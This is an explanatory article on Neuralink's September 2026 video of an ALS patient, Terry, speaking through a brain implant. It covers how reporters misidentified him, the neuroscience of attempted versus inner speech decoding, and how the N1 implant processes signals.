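# Neuralink's September 2026 demonstration of a patient's inner speech decoded into words

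## What Neuralink showed in September 2026

In September 2026 the American company Neuralink released two videos in which a man who has lost his voice tells his wife "I love you" through a brain implant and a computer speaker. The man has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles, including those used for speech. His implant is part of a brain-computer interface (BCI), a system that records brain activity and turns it into commands, text or sound. Neuralink, which Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, began with implants that let paralysed people move a cursor on a screen. The man in the videos is a volunteer in VOICE, an early study of the same implant in people with severe speech impairment.

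Neuralink posted the shorter video first. The 23-second clip appeared on 16 September with the caption "A beautiful surprise", according to Jin's *Neuralink показала, как пациент с помощью мысли сказал «Я люблю тебя»* (2026). In it, a man makes no sound, a synthetic voice says "I love you", and the woman near him embraces him, according to Life.ru's *Немой пациент смог сказать «Я люблю тебя» с помощью мозгового импланта* (2026). His lips do not move and the voice comes from a computer's loudspeaker, Zarhin (2026) writes in *השבב של מאסק החזיר לחולה ALS את הקול*, an explainer for the Israeli news site ynet. Musk reposted the clip. He called the demonstration moving and unexpected, according to IT Home's *Neuralink脑机新突破* (2026), a Chinese report whose wording may be a translation of the caption. Neuralink added a notice that its devices are investigational, that neither the US Food and Drug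 Administration (FDA) nor any other regulator has approved them, and that one participant's experience does not predict other participants' results.

A longer film, *Speaking With The Mind*, followed two days later, on Friday 18 September. It had passed 6.3 million views by the following Monday, according to *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026), the fullest written account of the film. Much of the film is a portrait of Terry, an extrovert who had recently made partner at his firm when his speech began to slur at business dinners. His wife would tease him about how much wine he had drunk, although he had drunk none. He had bulbar-onset ALS, the form that affects speech and swallowing first. He went on long-term disability and then retired. He says he hopes the implant will make him "part of the conversation again", and at the end he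 tells his wife, through the computer, that he loves her.

Anyone watching the clip can verify the man's still mouth, the computer voice, the three words and the embrace. Neuralink says the words began as activity in his brain, that software decoded them, and that the voice resembles the one he had before his illness. Only people who knew him can judge the resemblance, though his wife's reaction is some evidence for it. The 23-second clip doesn't show how many attempts came before this one, or whether he and the engineers had agreed on the phrase in advance. Still, there isn't much reason to suspect a trick. University laboratories have been turning brain activity into speech for several years, as Zarhin points out, and one patient in California has been doing it at home for more than two years, so a company with a working implant in the right place should be able to produce three words.

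### Terry or Kenneth Shock

Neuralink seems to have released the clip without naming the patient. Jin and Life.ru, who both worked from Neuralink's post, gave no name, and some other reporters gave the wrong one.

On 17 September, Darth Sahara (2026), in *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова*, identified the speaker as Kenneth Shock (spelt "Schock" in the article), the second VOICE participant, who had received his implant in January. The article credits the Australian site news.com.au. A day later, The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026) said, a little more cautiously, that the man was "identified in trial updates as Kenneth Shock". Myle, in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, presented the story as a demonstration Shock had given in March 2026.

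Accounts that draw on the longer film identify a different man, Terry. IT Home named him on 19 September. Quintet named him on 21 September and called him the third participant in VOICE. Zarhin also named him on 2 October.

The evidence for Terry is much stronger than the evidence for Shock. Neuralink names Terry in its own film, which also describes his career and diagnosis and shows his wife talking, and the company presumably knows who has its implants. The film ends with the words from the clip, which Quintet transcribes as "I, I love you", including a stumble that other reporters leave out. IT Home and Zarhin both name Terry as the patient in the short clip. (IT Home dates that clip to 18 September, which cannot be right because Darth Sahara had described it the day before. IT Home probably combined two posts.) The articles that name Shock contain little about him that required new footage.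 The newsletter Wyde (2026) had already reported his January implant, the conversion of his brain activity into phonemes (the distinct sounds that make up words), and his restored voice when it covered his own demonstration in March.

The mistake probably arose because the two men are so similar. Neuralink had posted about an unnamed man with ALS who spoke to his wife in a rebuilt voice. A reporter looking for him in mid-September would have found Kenneth Shock, who is also in VOICE, has ALS and is married, and whose wife calls his rebuilt voice "Original Ken". The same confusion may explain a detail that only The News International reports, that the participant started the system, thought the phrase and then confirmed it. Because the article attributes that sequence to Shock, it is weak evidence about what Terry did.

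The error matters because Terry is a second person in whom Neuralink says the method works. If the speaker were Shock, the September clip would show him doing, eight months after surgery, roughly what he had already done in March. In a very small trial, a second person provides more information than another video of the first.

### How a silent man can still produce speech signals

In Zarhin's outline of speech production, the brain chooses words, arranges them into a sentence and plans the sounds, then moves dozens of muscles in the lips, tongue, jaw, throat and breathing system with exact timing. Zarhin places the planning in areas of the frontal lobe and the execution in the motor cortex, the strip of the brain's surface that controls movement. The part of that strip that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx is the speech motor cortex.

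ALS disrupts the later steps in this chain. Motor nerve cells in the brain and spinal cord die, and the muscles stop receiving regular signals. The bulbar form is named after the lower part of the brainstem, which controls the muscles of speech and swallowing, and it affects those muscles first. That is why Terry was slurring his words while he was still going to business dinners. ALS usually affects language much less, so a person with the disease can typically find the words and build the sentence but has no way to say it.

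Experiments with patients have shown that the speech motor cortex can stay useful in people with ALS, even though the disease damages cells there and leaves the region without working muscles to direct. Brown University (2023) described a woman with ALS in the BrainGate trials, a long-running academic programme of brain implants, who could no longer use her lips, tongue, larynx and jaw to form sounds clearly. When she tried to speak, sensors recorded activity in the speech areas of her cortex, and a computer turned it into text at 62 words a minute, more than three times the previous record. Casey Harrell, another BrainGate participant with ALS, cannot reliably move his mouth or hands, but he composed his share of Harrell and Card's *Living life through a brain-computer interface* by attempting to speak and to move a cursor. Card writes that those intentions never reach Harrell's muscles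 "but still produce distinctive activity in his motor cortex".

A speech BCI can work only if attempts to say different things produce different patterns in the recording. Nerve cells communicate in brief electrical pulses, which nearby electrodes pick up. During training, the user tries to say words already stored in the computer, and the software learns which patterns of activity go with which sounds. It then uses new activity to estimate which sounds the person is trying to make. The system picks up the command in the cortex, before it reaches the part of the pathway that the disease has damaged.

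Moving a cursor by thought rests on the same principle. Wanting to move a finger produces activity in one part of the motor cortex, and wanting to move the tongue produces it in another. A speech BCI is therefore, strictly speaking, a kind of motor BCI, as The Verge explained in *Did Neuralink make the wrong bet?*. The method suits people with ALS because the disease leaves enough of the motor cortex working, but a stroke that destroys that region removes the source of the signal. Paradromics, a Neuralink competitor, hopes eventually to help such stroke patients by recording from an area further back in the brain that is involved in both spoken and internal speech.

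None of this settles whether Terry was trying to speak or only saying the words inwardly, and reporters have described it both ways.

### From the cursor to the voice

Neuralink worked on hand movement before speech. On 28 January 2024 Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down in an accident, became the first person to receive its implant. In *The Merge*, Vance describes how a surgeon removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull and a robot sewed very fine threads, laced with electrodes, into his motor cortex. By March he could move a cursor on a laptop and use it to play chess.

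The cursor already let some people talk, but slowly. Brad Smith was the first person with ALS to get the implant, as Wexler reported in *1st ALS patient to get Neuralink brain implant finds new voice*. He moves a cursor by thought to pick letters and words, and a text-to-speech program reads the result aloud. In November 2025, a reporter from The Verge watched him take one minute and 17 seconds to give a 16-word answer, a rate of about 12 words a minute. Participants have since typed faster by imagining finger movements on a digital keyboard. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives their speed as 40 words a minute and Neuralink's target for VOICE as 140, the pace of conversation. The BrainGate volunteer had already reached 62 words a minute in 2023 using attempted speech, well above the typists' 40.

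Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, told The Verge that cursor control was the wrong place to begin, and that the ability to talk to one's family again is the largest improvement a BCI can offer. He has an interest in that view, since his company put speech first. Sergey Stavisky, who helped lead a prominent speech-implant study at the University of California, Davis, disagreed. He said that when Neuralink started in 2016, academic trials had made cursor control a safe bet, and nobody could yet say that of speech. (Stavisky has been a paid consultant to Neuralink and also has a connection to Paradromics' trial.) Patients differ in what they want, too. Spero Koulouras, a former software engineer with ALS who can neither speak nor use his limbs, would choose cursor control "by a mile", because he spends his days writing code and designing in 3D. But he also calls family gatherings "torturous",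 since he cannot get a joke in while it is still funny. Terry, who loved to talk and whose wife says his voice was part of who he was, is close to the ideal candidate for a speech implant.

In May 2025, Neuralink began recruiting for a speech trial at a hospital in Abu Dhabi. In October it opened another at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, using the same hardware its cursor users have. The registry entry for Neuralink's *VOICE* trial lists a start date of 3 October 2025 and a planned enrolment of six.

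Kenneth Shock received his implant in January 2026. On 24 March Neuralink released the demonstration *Translating Thought To Speech*, in which the system turns his brain activity into audible words in the voice he had before ALS altered it. Reporters disagreed about how much speech he had left. Wyde wrote that he had lost the ability to speak, while The Verge, describing a video of the same date without naming him, wrote that the participant could still speak but was hard to understand. The Verge's account is probably closer to the truth, because TweakTown's *Elon Musk's Neuralink is now letting people talk with their minds* also describes the disease as slowly taking his speech away. (TweakTown calls him Neuralink's "second patient", but he was second only in VOICE, since the company had 21 participants by the end of that January.) In April Neuralink included him in a film of several participants,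 in which he used the system to say "I'm talking to you with my mind", as Tesla North reported in *Neuralink Patients Describe Brain Implant as “Life-Changing” in New Video* (2026). On this evidence, Neuralink had already shown most of what impressed people in September by the spring, though the September participant was a different man who had apparently lost more of his speech.

The only account of Terry's own progress is Neuralink's film. According to Quintet, the team placed his implant in the speech motor region, where 3,000 channels, or separate electrical recordings, feed a live display. When Terry attempted to speak, the channels lit up. This is decent evidence that the electrodes pick up something tied to the attempt, but not yet evidence of decoding. Decoding requires the pattern to differ from one sound to the next, and a display can light up in much the same way for all of them.

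Terry's first successful output was "hello world", the phrase programmers use to check that a new system runs. The engineers probably asked him for it, which would make it a test of whether the software could recover a phrase they already had in mind. The team then built a decoder, the trained software that maps brain activity to speech, and connected it to a copy of his natural voice. Terry said through the speakers, "Hello, how are you doing today?" and someone on the team told him, "You just got your voice back." This greeting is a harder test than "hello world", but it is still among the most predictable sentences in English. "I love you", which closes the film, is shorter and at least as predictable. His wife says in the film that being able to converse with him again "means the world to us", although the exchanges that Quintet recounts are single sentences rather than a conversation.

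In late October, Neuralink reported that one participant's output was 75 words a minute, with 5.8 per cent of the words wrong, according to IT Home's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026).

The implant is still experimental and available only through trials, and Quintet expects wider availability to take years. Volunteers must live within a few hours' drive of a trial site, have a caregiver and not have certain other serious conditions. Neuralink approached Koulouras about its speech trial in June 2025, but his breathing was weak, so he would first have needed a tracheostomy, a surgical opening in the windpipe, and he declined.

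## Inner speech, attempted speech and thought

Researchers who build speech implants distinguish between thinking the words "I love you", imagining them and trying to say them, because software that decodes one of these activities may do badly on another.

To speak aloud, a person moves the breathing muscles, larynx, tongue, jaw and lips to produce sound. In mouthed speech, which researchers also call mimed speech, the lips, tongue and jaw move but the voice stays off. Attempted speech is a real effort to speak, regardless of what the muscles do. A man with ALS who tries to speak is attempting speech whether he produces a groan that strangers can't understand or nothing at all. Attempted speech without movement is therefore closer to a failed movement than to imagination.

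Inner speech is having words in mind without trying to say them. Francis Willett, who co-directs a neural prosthetics laboratory at Stanford, told Stanford Medicine (2025) that it means imagining the sounds of speech, the feeling of speaking, or both. Someone who silently says "Tuesday" may faintly feel the tongue tapping behind the teeth, or may only hear the word in their head. *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026) describes the common experience as a faint auditory image of words, in one's own voice or a more generic one. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues, 2025), the main study of whether an implant can read inner speech, tested three versions: imagining the movements of speaking, the sound of one's own voice, and the sound of someone else's.

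People also think without words. They recall faces, judge whether a sofa will fit through a door, and want coffee before any word for it comes to mind. Some people report little or no inner voice. Zimmer (2025), who covered the Stanford work for The New York Times, reports that the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko has one and her husband does not. How much of human thinking depends on language is still disputed. A decoder that turns brain activity into phonemes cannot decode thoughts that have no words, so the implant could not detect Terry's love for his wife. He had to put it into a sentence, and then do something with that sentence that the electrodes could register.

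### Hard cases

Attempted speech is better defined by effort than by visible results. When a completely paralysed person tries to speak, nothing moves, so an observer can't tell the attempt from silent imagining. A definition based on visible results would imply that this person can no longer attempt to speak. There is some evidence of the effort in the brain as well as in the person's own report. One of Kunz and colleagues' volunteers could move only his eyes, but his motor cortex still responded more strongly when he tried to say words than when he imagined them.

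Silent reading is harder to classify because it doesn't always involve inner speech. Many people hear a voice or feel slight speech movements when they read. Others have little sense of a voice, and fast readers may stop hearing one for whole paragraphs. Reading is best treated as an activity that often produces inner speech, rather than as a form of it.

Counting in the head is usually inner speech, because the person runs through the number words in order. Seeing at a glance that there are three cups on a table isn't, since nobody needs to say "one, two, three" to do that. Counting also shows that people can use inner speech without meaning to communicate. The person wants the total and doesn't intend to tell anyone the numbers along the way, although Kunz and colleagues could recover traces of them.

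When a song is stuck in someone's head, the melody alone is imagined sound but not speech. If the lyrics come with it, the words are inner speech, typically in the singer's voice, and the person may badly want them to stop. *The ConDialInt Model*, a theoretical and brain-imaging paper, classifies inner speech by how condensed or complete the words are, whether there is one voice or a dialogue, and whether the person produces the words on purpose or they arise while the mind wanders. In this classification, a stuck lyric is complete, in one voice and unintentional.

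The ambiguity of the word "intention" causes confusion in reports about Neuralink. A person can intend to produce a sentence in the mind or to move the mouth, and deliberate inner speech involves only the first intention. Darth Sahara writes that the implant needs a conscious mental act and does not pick up spontaneous thoughts. This rules out a song stuck in someone's head, but it doesn't establish whether the conscious act was an attempt to speak or a sentence said silently.

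### Imagined words in the motor cortex

Electrodes over the speech motor cortex were meant to detect attempts to speak. Before the study by Kunz and colleagues, it was not obvious that they would also detect inner speech. If inner speech used the same cells in the same way as attempted speech, it would be hard to explain why people don't say aloud every sentence they think.

Four volunteers in the BrainGate2 trial took part, all with small grids of electrodes in the precentral gyrus, the ridge of cortex that contains the speech motor areas. The paper identifies them by codes. T12, a woman of 68, had bulbar-onset ALS, the form Terry has. T15, a man of 45 with ALS, is evidently Casey Harrell, whom Zimmer names as a participant. T16, a woman of 52, had a brainstem stroke about 19 years before joining the trial. These three could still make some speech sounds, but untrained listeners couldn't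 understand them. T17, a man of 33 with ALS, depended on a ventilator and communicated with his eyes.

The first experiment used seven one-syllable words, among them "kite" and "day". The researchers chose words of similar length with no phonemes in common, so that a classifier would have to rely on the sounds rather than on how long each word took. A word appeared above a red square. When the word vanished and the square turned green, the volunteer tried to say the word aloud, tried to mouth it, or imagined it in one of the three ways, depending on the block of trials. In other blocks, the volunteers listened to recordings of the words or read them silently. A simple statistical classifier then predicted the word from half a second of brain activity. Random guessing would be right one time in seven, or 14.3 per cent.

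In three of the four volunteers, decoding signals from the lowest part of the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, gave better-than-chance results in all seven tasks. The decoder identified T12's words correctly 97.9 per cent of the time when she tried to say them aloud and 72.6 per cent when she imagined the movements. The results varied a lot between people. Zimmer reports that guesses about Harrell's imagined words were not much better than random.

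In the strangest result, the classifier identified the words T16 heard 92.1 per cent of the time, but the words she tried to say only 80.0 per cent. Activity in a speech motor area therefore doesn't prove that a person is trying to move, or even producing speech. Kunz and colleagues suggest that the area may hold something like an abstract goal for speech, in terms of sound or movement, which other motor regions may or may not carry out. So we can't tell from the position of Terry's implant what he was doing in Neuralink's demonstration.

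The researchers then asked how the patterns for attempted and imagined words are related. The brain might keep them in separate "subspaces", with inner speech using combinations of cell activity that don't affect the muscles. Monkeys and people seem to do something like this when they prepare to reach with an arm. Alternatively, inner speech might use the same patterns as attempted speech, but too weakly to cause movement.

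The second idea fits the data better. Call the average pattern of activity when a volunteer attempts a word *a*(word), and the average pattern when they imagine it *i*(word). Each pattern is a list of 128 numbers, two for each electrode in a grid of 64. Let *A* and *I* be the averages of these patterns over all seven words. What Kunz and colleagues found is then, roughly:

*i*(word) − *I* ≈ *k* × (*a*(word) − *A*), where *k* is less than 1.

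If the attempted "kite" lies far from the attempted "day" and close to a third word, the imagined versions have the same arrangement but are closer together. Listening and silent reading also produced smaller versions of the arrangement. The match was high except in one of T17's grids, where it was poor.

This comparison first subtracts *A* and *I*, which removes any overall difference between attempting and imagining. The researchers had recorded the two activities in separate blocks, and the average firing of cells near an electrode drifts over a session, so drift alone might have caused a gap between *A* and *I*. They therefore ran a second experiment in which attempted and imagined words came in random order within the same block.

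In all four volunteers, attempting to speak words rather than imagining them shifted the neural patterns for all the words in a consistent direction, *A* − *I*, which Kunz and colleagues call the "motor-intent" dimension. In T12, T16 and T17 the shift was about as large as the differences between words, and in Harrell it was larger. When the team removed this dimension from the data, a classifier could identify the word about as well as before, but it more often confused an attempted "kite" with an imagined one. It could still distinguish the two to some extent, probably because the attempted patterns remained larger.

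Summaries of the study tend to mention only the difference in signal strength. NINDS, the US government's neurological research institute, explains that attempted speech gave stronger signals on average, which let the decoder distinguish it from inner speech. Strength does help, but it would be a poor guide alone because a weak attempt and vivid imagined speech might look alike. The separate shift makes the distinction much more reliable. The most important evidence comes from T17, who showed the shift even though nothing in his face moved during either task, so it can't simply be a by-product of moving muscles.

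### Imagined sentences

Seven words are too few for conversation. Kunz and colleagues also tested whole sentences, with T12, Harrell and T16. A sentence appeared on a screen, the volunteer said it silently at their own pace, and the system wrote out its prediction in real time. The researchers trained the software on up to an hour of each volunteer's imagined sentences, along with older recordings of that person's attempted speech.

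Each volunteer chose the kind of inner speech that felt most consistent. T12 imagined the movements of speaking, and T16 imagined hearing her own voice. Harrell began by imagining movements, but for the large-vocabulary tests he settled on imagining that he moved his mouth and a well-known actor's voice came out.

The standard measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the sentence the person was supposed to say. The ranges below are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

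| Vocabulary | Volunteer | Word error rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | T12 | 24% | 18.5–28.0% |
| 50 words | T15 (Harrell) | 14% | 9.9–20.2% |
| 50 words | T16 | 33% | 21.8–41.1% |
| 125,000 words | T15 and T16, best result | 26% | 15.5–32.3% |
| 125,000 words | T15 and T16, worst result | 54% | 42.5–65.3% |

With a 50-word vocabulary, the best result was about one wrong word in seven, which a tolerant listener could cope with. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which covers nearly everything people say, the system got between a quarter and a half of the words wrong, and a sentence with half its words wrong is usually useless. But Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* notes that earlier inner-speech decoders could handle only a handful of words, so this was a large step.

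The ranges for the large-vocabulary tests are wide partly because the tests were short, with 15, 29 and 25 sentences in the three sessions. After decoding each sentence, the software could also use the correct version to adjust itself before the next, which is rarely possible in ordinary conversation. The tests were copy tasks in which the researchers supplied the sentences, although Scientific American writes that participants needed only to think a sentence they wanted to say. Nobody in the study held a free conversation by inner speech.

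Kunz and colleagues also compared inner with attempted speech on the same 50-word sentences. Decoding worked better on attempted speech for Harrell and T16, and about equally well on both for T12. A decoder trained only on attempted speech also decoded inner speech better than chance for all three volunteers. This is what one would expect if the two share a neural code, and it makes it harder to infer from a system's training whether a user is attempting speech or only imagining it.

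Attempted speech is easier to decode, but the volunteers preferred inner speech because it took less physical effort and looked more natural from outside. In slides for a hearing of the German Ethics Council, Willett (2025) quotes T15 describing attempted speech as being "stuck in quicksand" under a weighted blanket or two. Willett hypothesizes that imagined speech could also be faster, since a person with paralysis who tries to speak has to struggle with weak muscles and manage their breath. T16's recordings fit this hypothesis. Activity peaked two to four seconds after the signal to begin when she attempted to say a word aloud, and much earlier when she imagined saying it.

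The system Harrell uses at home still decodes attempted speech, according to Tech Times UK's *Brain Implant Helps ALS Patient Speak Again* (2026). He has tried both methods and found inner speech more comfortable. He most likely still uses attempted speech, although it is tiring, because that method gets more words right.

### Evidence from other parts of the brain

Researchers using electrodes that record individual cells decoded inner speech from the parietal lobe before they decoded it from the motor cortex, which lies further forward. In *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, Wandelt, Bjånes and colleagues (2024) recorded from the supramarginal gyrus, a parietal region that takes part in processing the sounds of words. People with damage there can have trouble judging silently whether two words rhyme.

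Two volunteers took part, both paralysed in all four limbs but able to speak. They saw or heard a word, waited, said it internally, waited again and then said it aloud. The eight words were six real ones (battlefield, cowboy, python, spoon, swimming and telephone) and two invented ones, "nifzig" and "bindip". In a live test, the decoder picked the correct internally spoken word 79 per cent of the time for the first volunteer and 23 per cent for the second, against a chance level of 12.5 per cent.

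The two volunteers' results differ too much for an average to be useful. The first result is impressive, and it took only 16 to 20 training trials. The second shows only a weak signal. Fewer of the cells near the second volunteer's electrodes responded differently to different words, and the decoder did best on "spoon" and "swimming". One possible reason for the weak signal is that the surgeons chose the implant sites from brain scans of volunteers thinking about grasping, not speaking. In the first volunteer, internal speech, reading and speech aloud produced partly similar patterns of brain activity, much as Kunz and colleagues later found in the motor cortex. The invented words were as easy to separate as the real ones, which suggests that the cells encoded sounds rather than meanings.

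The volunteers in Wandelt and colleagues' study could talk, so they might have been making tiny mouth movements during the "internal" phase. To check, the team recorded from the primary somatosensory cortex, which receives sensation from the body. It became active when the volunteers spoke aloud but not when they spoke internally. That is reasonable evidence that they kept still, but the electrodes were in that region's arm and hand area and could have missed a very small tongue movement.

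In studies of healthy people, the boundary between imagining and acting looks less sharp. *Neurophysiological evidence of motor preparation in inner speech* reports that the kind of slow electrical wave that normally precedes a movement also appears before a person silently produces a phoneme. The wave differed from the one before listening to a phoneme, and the same experiment with speech aloud gave the same pattern. The paper concludes that inner speech may be "a kind of action". In 2026, Cohen and Zhang scanned eight people's brains while they inwardly repeated syllables, either softly or loudly. Activity in speech motor areas rose with the imagined loudness. Eight is a small group, but the finding makes sense, and it means that people can raise the level of brain activity in their inner speech.

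*The ConDialInt Model* reports brain scans in which deliberate inner speech in one's own voice activated premotor areas on both sides of the brain and language areas on the left. Kunz and colleagues also found their best signals in the premotor cortex. Harrell had one electrode grid in the primary motor cortex, just behind it, where the researchers found only weak traces of imagining another voice, listening and reading. This result comes from one grid in one man, but if it holds more generally, a few millimetres could affect how much inner speech an implant picks up. Quintet places Terry's electrodes in the "speech motor region", which could mean either area.

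### What Terry was probably doing

The argument that Neuralink decoded inner speech goes like this:

1. Terry's lips did not move.
2. He only thought the words.
3. The computer said the words he meant.
4. So the implant decoded inner speech.

Terry's still lips are weak evidence that he was only imagining speech, because he has bulbar ALS. If a person can't move his lips, they stay still whether he is trying to speak or only imagining it, as T17's did. If Terry can still move his, the stillness is more informative, because he must have been holding back. He may well have some movement left, since ALS can destroy a person's speech long before it paralyses the face. T12 had been severely impaired for nearly eight years and could still make vowel sounds when she tried to talk. Quintet doesn't say how much movement Terry has left.

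The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that Terry only thought the words. The best support for it is IT Home's report, apparently based on Neuralink's description, that he first trained the algorithm by attempting to speak and afterwards needed only to think the words. If that is accurate and precise, he moved from attempted to inner speech. The News International also reports that the speaker used "only his thoughts", but it misidentifies him.

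Other accounts suggest that Terry was attempting to speak. Zarhin writes that the chip picked up activity each time he tried to speak. Quintet writes that he was attempting to speak when the channels became active, but elsewhere in the same article says he used "thought alone". Darth Sahara, who mistook the speaker for Kenneth Shock, writes that the speaker imagined saying the phrase and, in the same sentence, that the system read signals on their way to the tongue and larynx.

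These descriptions need not conflict if the writers used "thought" loosely. To a journalist, a man who strains to speak and produces no movement has "only thought" the words. The same loose usage appears in Neuro pod's YouTube commentary *Man Speaks Again w/ Neuralink Brain Chip*, which replays parts of Neuralink's own March film of Shock. In one scene, a team member explains that the goal is for Shock to "simply just intend to move his mouth" and for the system to decode his speech. By the definitions above, that is attempted speech without movement. Moments later the computer says "I'm talking to you with my mind", and the commentator describes this last stage of training as just thinking about speaking.

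In the same scene, someone asks what was different about the successful try, and Shock, apparently, answers, "Putting more effort in, more intention". A team member replies that this modulates his neural signals more. This suggests attempted speech, which takes more effort than inner speech and produced larger signals in Kunz and colleagues' study. It isn't conclusive, because Cohen and Zhang's volunteers also produced more activity by imagining more loudly. Shock is also a different participant from Terry, but he was using the same company's implant six months earlier, and it would be a little surprising if the team had switched to a harder signal for its next participant without saying so.

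The match between the words Terry meant and the words the computer said is good evidence that the system decoded something, but it doesn't favour inner speech over attempted speech. Attempted speech would produce a match, but inner speech might too, even with a decoder trained only on attempts, as Kunz and colleagues found. So the fact that Terry trained the system by trying to speak doesn't prove that he was still trying in September.

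The error rate also suggests, less strongly, that the participant was attempting to speak. The 5.8 per cent rate that Neuralink announced in October came from a system with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and from one participant's first week of use, according to IT Home. Kunz and colleagues' best result for inner speech with a vocabulary of that size was 26 per cent, more than four times as high. Neuralink records from far more channels than the 256 electrodes that most of Kunz and colleagues' volunteers had, so it may have made inner speech much easier to decode, but attempted speech is the less surprising explanation. The company did not say what kind of task it used, or whether the participant was Terry.

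The evidence favours attempted speech with no visible movement. Terry trained the system that way, accounts of the recordings describe him as trying, and in March Neuralink described its aim as decoding an intention to move the mouth. Inner speech is still possible. It has been decoded in the laboratory, it is less tiring than attempted speech, and a user whose decoder responds to faint attempts has good reason to try less hard over time. He could shift from attempted to inner speech without noticing.

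Asking Terry would be a sensible start. He knows better than anyone whether he is trying to move his mouth, though after months of practice he might find it hard to describe. Small electrodes on the skin of his face and throat could detect muscle activity too faint to see. Any such activity would be strong evidence against pure inner speech, but finding none would leave the question open, because the disease may have stopped the muscles from responding.

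The decisive test would be to repeat with Terry the measurement that Kunz and colleagues made with T17. Terry would attempt some words and imagine others, in random order within the same session. The difference between the average patterns for attempted and imagined words would give his motor-intent direction. He would then say "I love you" to his wife in the way he normally does, and the engineers would check whether the activity along that direction was closer to that of attempted or imagined words. They would have to do all of this on the same day because the signals drift. The test needs no new surgery or working muscles, and seven short words were enough for T17.

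## The implant and the signals it records

Terry has either the N1, the implant Neuralink has used in people since 2024, or a larger successor to it. Both would work in broadly the same way, with a chip set in the skull reducing the electrode recordings to an amount of data small enough to send by radio.

### From a nerve cell to a computer

When a nerve cell fires, the voltage across its membrane reverses for about a thousandth of a second. Neuroscientists call this pulse a spike. It slightly changes the voltage in the fluid around the cell, and an electrode, a tiny patch of exposed metal, can pick up the change if it is close enough. In Scientific American's *What It's like to Live with a Brain Chip*, the neuroscientist Douglas Weber compares picking up a spike to recording two people chatting in a packed stadium, where a distant microphone would record only the roar of the crowd.

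DJ Seo, a co-founder of Neuralink, explained the rest of the chain in a 2024 interview, published in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. About 40 cells can lie within range of an N1 electrode, he said, but most of them are quiet, and in practice the electrode picks up two or three at most. The implant then processes the signal in four steps:

1. A chip amplifies the faint voltage from each electrode.
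2. The chip measures that voltage almost 20,000 times a second and turns each measurement into a 10-bit number.
3. An algorithm on the chip checks for spikes. It reduces each candidate to six numbers (the heights of its three humps and the times at which they occur) and estimates whether it is a real spike.
4. The implant sends the results by Bluetooth, in batches covering 15 milliseconds, to a phone or computer that runs the decoder.

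The third step is there because the raw recording is too big to send:

1,024 electrodes × 20,000 measurements × 10 bits ≈ 200 million bits per second.

Bluetooth can carry only a small fraction of that data rate, and a more powerful radio would heat the brain. If the implant instead sent one yes-or-no value per electrode every 15 milliseconds, it would transmit about 68,000 bits per second, roughly 3,000 times less.

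The computer never receives the raw recording, so nobody can go back and look for spikes that the chip missed. It therefore makes sense to set the detector leniently. *An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels* (Musk, 2019) describes a wired prototype that Neuralink tested in rats. It reports that a detector allowing about one false spike every five seconds worked better than a stricter one that might reject real spikes.

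### The N1 and its surgical robot

The N1 is about the size of a US quarter and nine millimetres thick. It fills the hole the surgeon cuts in the skull, and the skin closes over it, leaving a slight bump. A rechargeable battery takes up most of the space inside, and the user charges it through the skin with an external coil. Charging can heat the implant, which must not warm the surrounding tissue by two degrees Celsius or more, so Neuralink shields the metal battery from the charger's magnetic field. The case is made of a plastic common in pill packaging, which lets the field through.

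Neuralink says the N1 has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, or 16 per thread. Each thread is less than 0.005 millimetres thick and, at its widest, no wider than a hair. The electrodes on a thread sit 0.2 millimetres apart, so each thread records from several depths of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Aigazine's *Neuralink upgrades N1 brain implant* and Basenor's *Neuralink's Laser-Milled Needles* describe a version with 128 threads of eight electrodes each. Neither is a strong source, and the total would still be 1,024 electrodes.

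The threads are too fine to place by hand, so Neuralink built a robot, the R1, to insert them. Each thread ends in a tiny loop. The robot hooks a needle through the loop, pushes the thread into the cortex and pulls the needle out, leaving the thread behind. Its cameras help it avoid blood vessels, because damaging them can cause inflammation. A surgeon still opens the skull and the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, and closes up afterwards. Noland Arbaugh's operation took about three and a half hours, including about 30 minutes for the robot's part. The robot used one of the roughly 40 needles the team had brought in case of breakage.

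### 1,024 electrodes or 3,000 channels

The 3,000 channels that Quintet reports for Terry are about three times as many as an N1 has. There are three plausible explanations.

Terry may have a newer implant. Neuralink has been working towards 3,000 channels for years. One version of its 2019 prototype for rats had 3,072 electrodes, and in 2024 Seo hoped the next implant would have 3,000 channels by the end of that year. That plan evidently slipped, because in January 2026 Musk wrote that a next-generation device with "3X capability" would be ready later in the year, subject to regulators, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability*. Tripling the earlier implant's 1,024 channels would give 3,072, or about 3,000. The dates also fit, because Terry came after Kenneth Shock, who received his implant in January 2026.

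He could also have three N1s. Neuralink has put two implants in some of its monkeys, one on each side of the brain, and Seo said multiple implants in people were a goal. But three N1s over the speech motor cortex would require three coin-sized holes close together in the skull, or operations on both sides of the head. Quintet also refers to "the device", in the singular.

The number may instead be a count of measurements. Software can extract more than one measurement from an electrode; Kunz and colleagues took two from each of theirs. A display could therefore show 3,000 lines of data from 1,024 electrodes, and a journalist watching the film could not easily tell the difference.

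The newer implant is the most likely of the three, but the available evidence isn't conclusive. Neuralink's registry entry for VOICE names the N1, and TweakTown says that Shock has one. The NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre, a British hospital research centre that takes part in another Neuralink trial, still described the N1 in 2026 as having just over 1,000 electrodes (*Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*). Terry could still have a larger model, because VOICE is an early feasibility study, in which a company can still change its design, and Neuralink might keep the name N1 for the new version.

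If Terry does have a new device, the durability results from earlier participants tell us less about his.

### Why speech needs many electrodes

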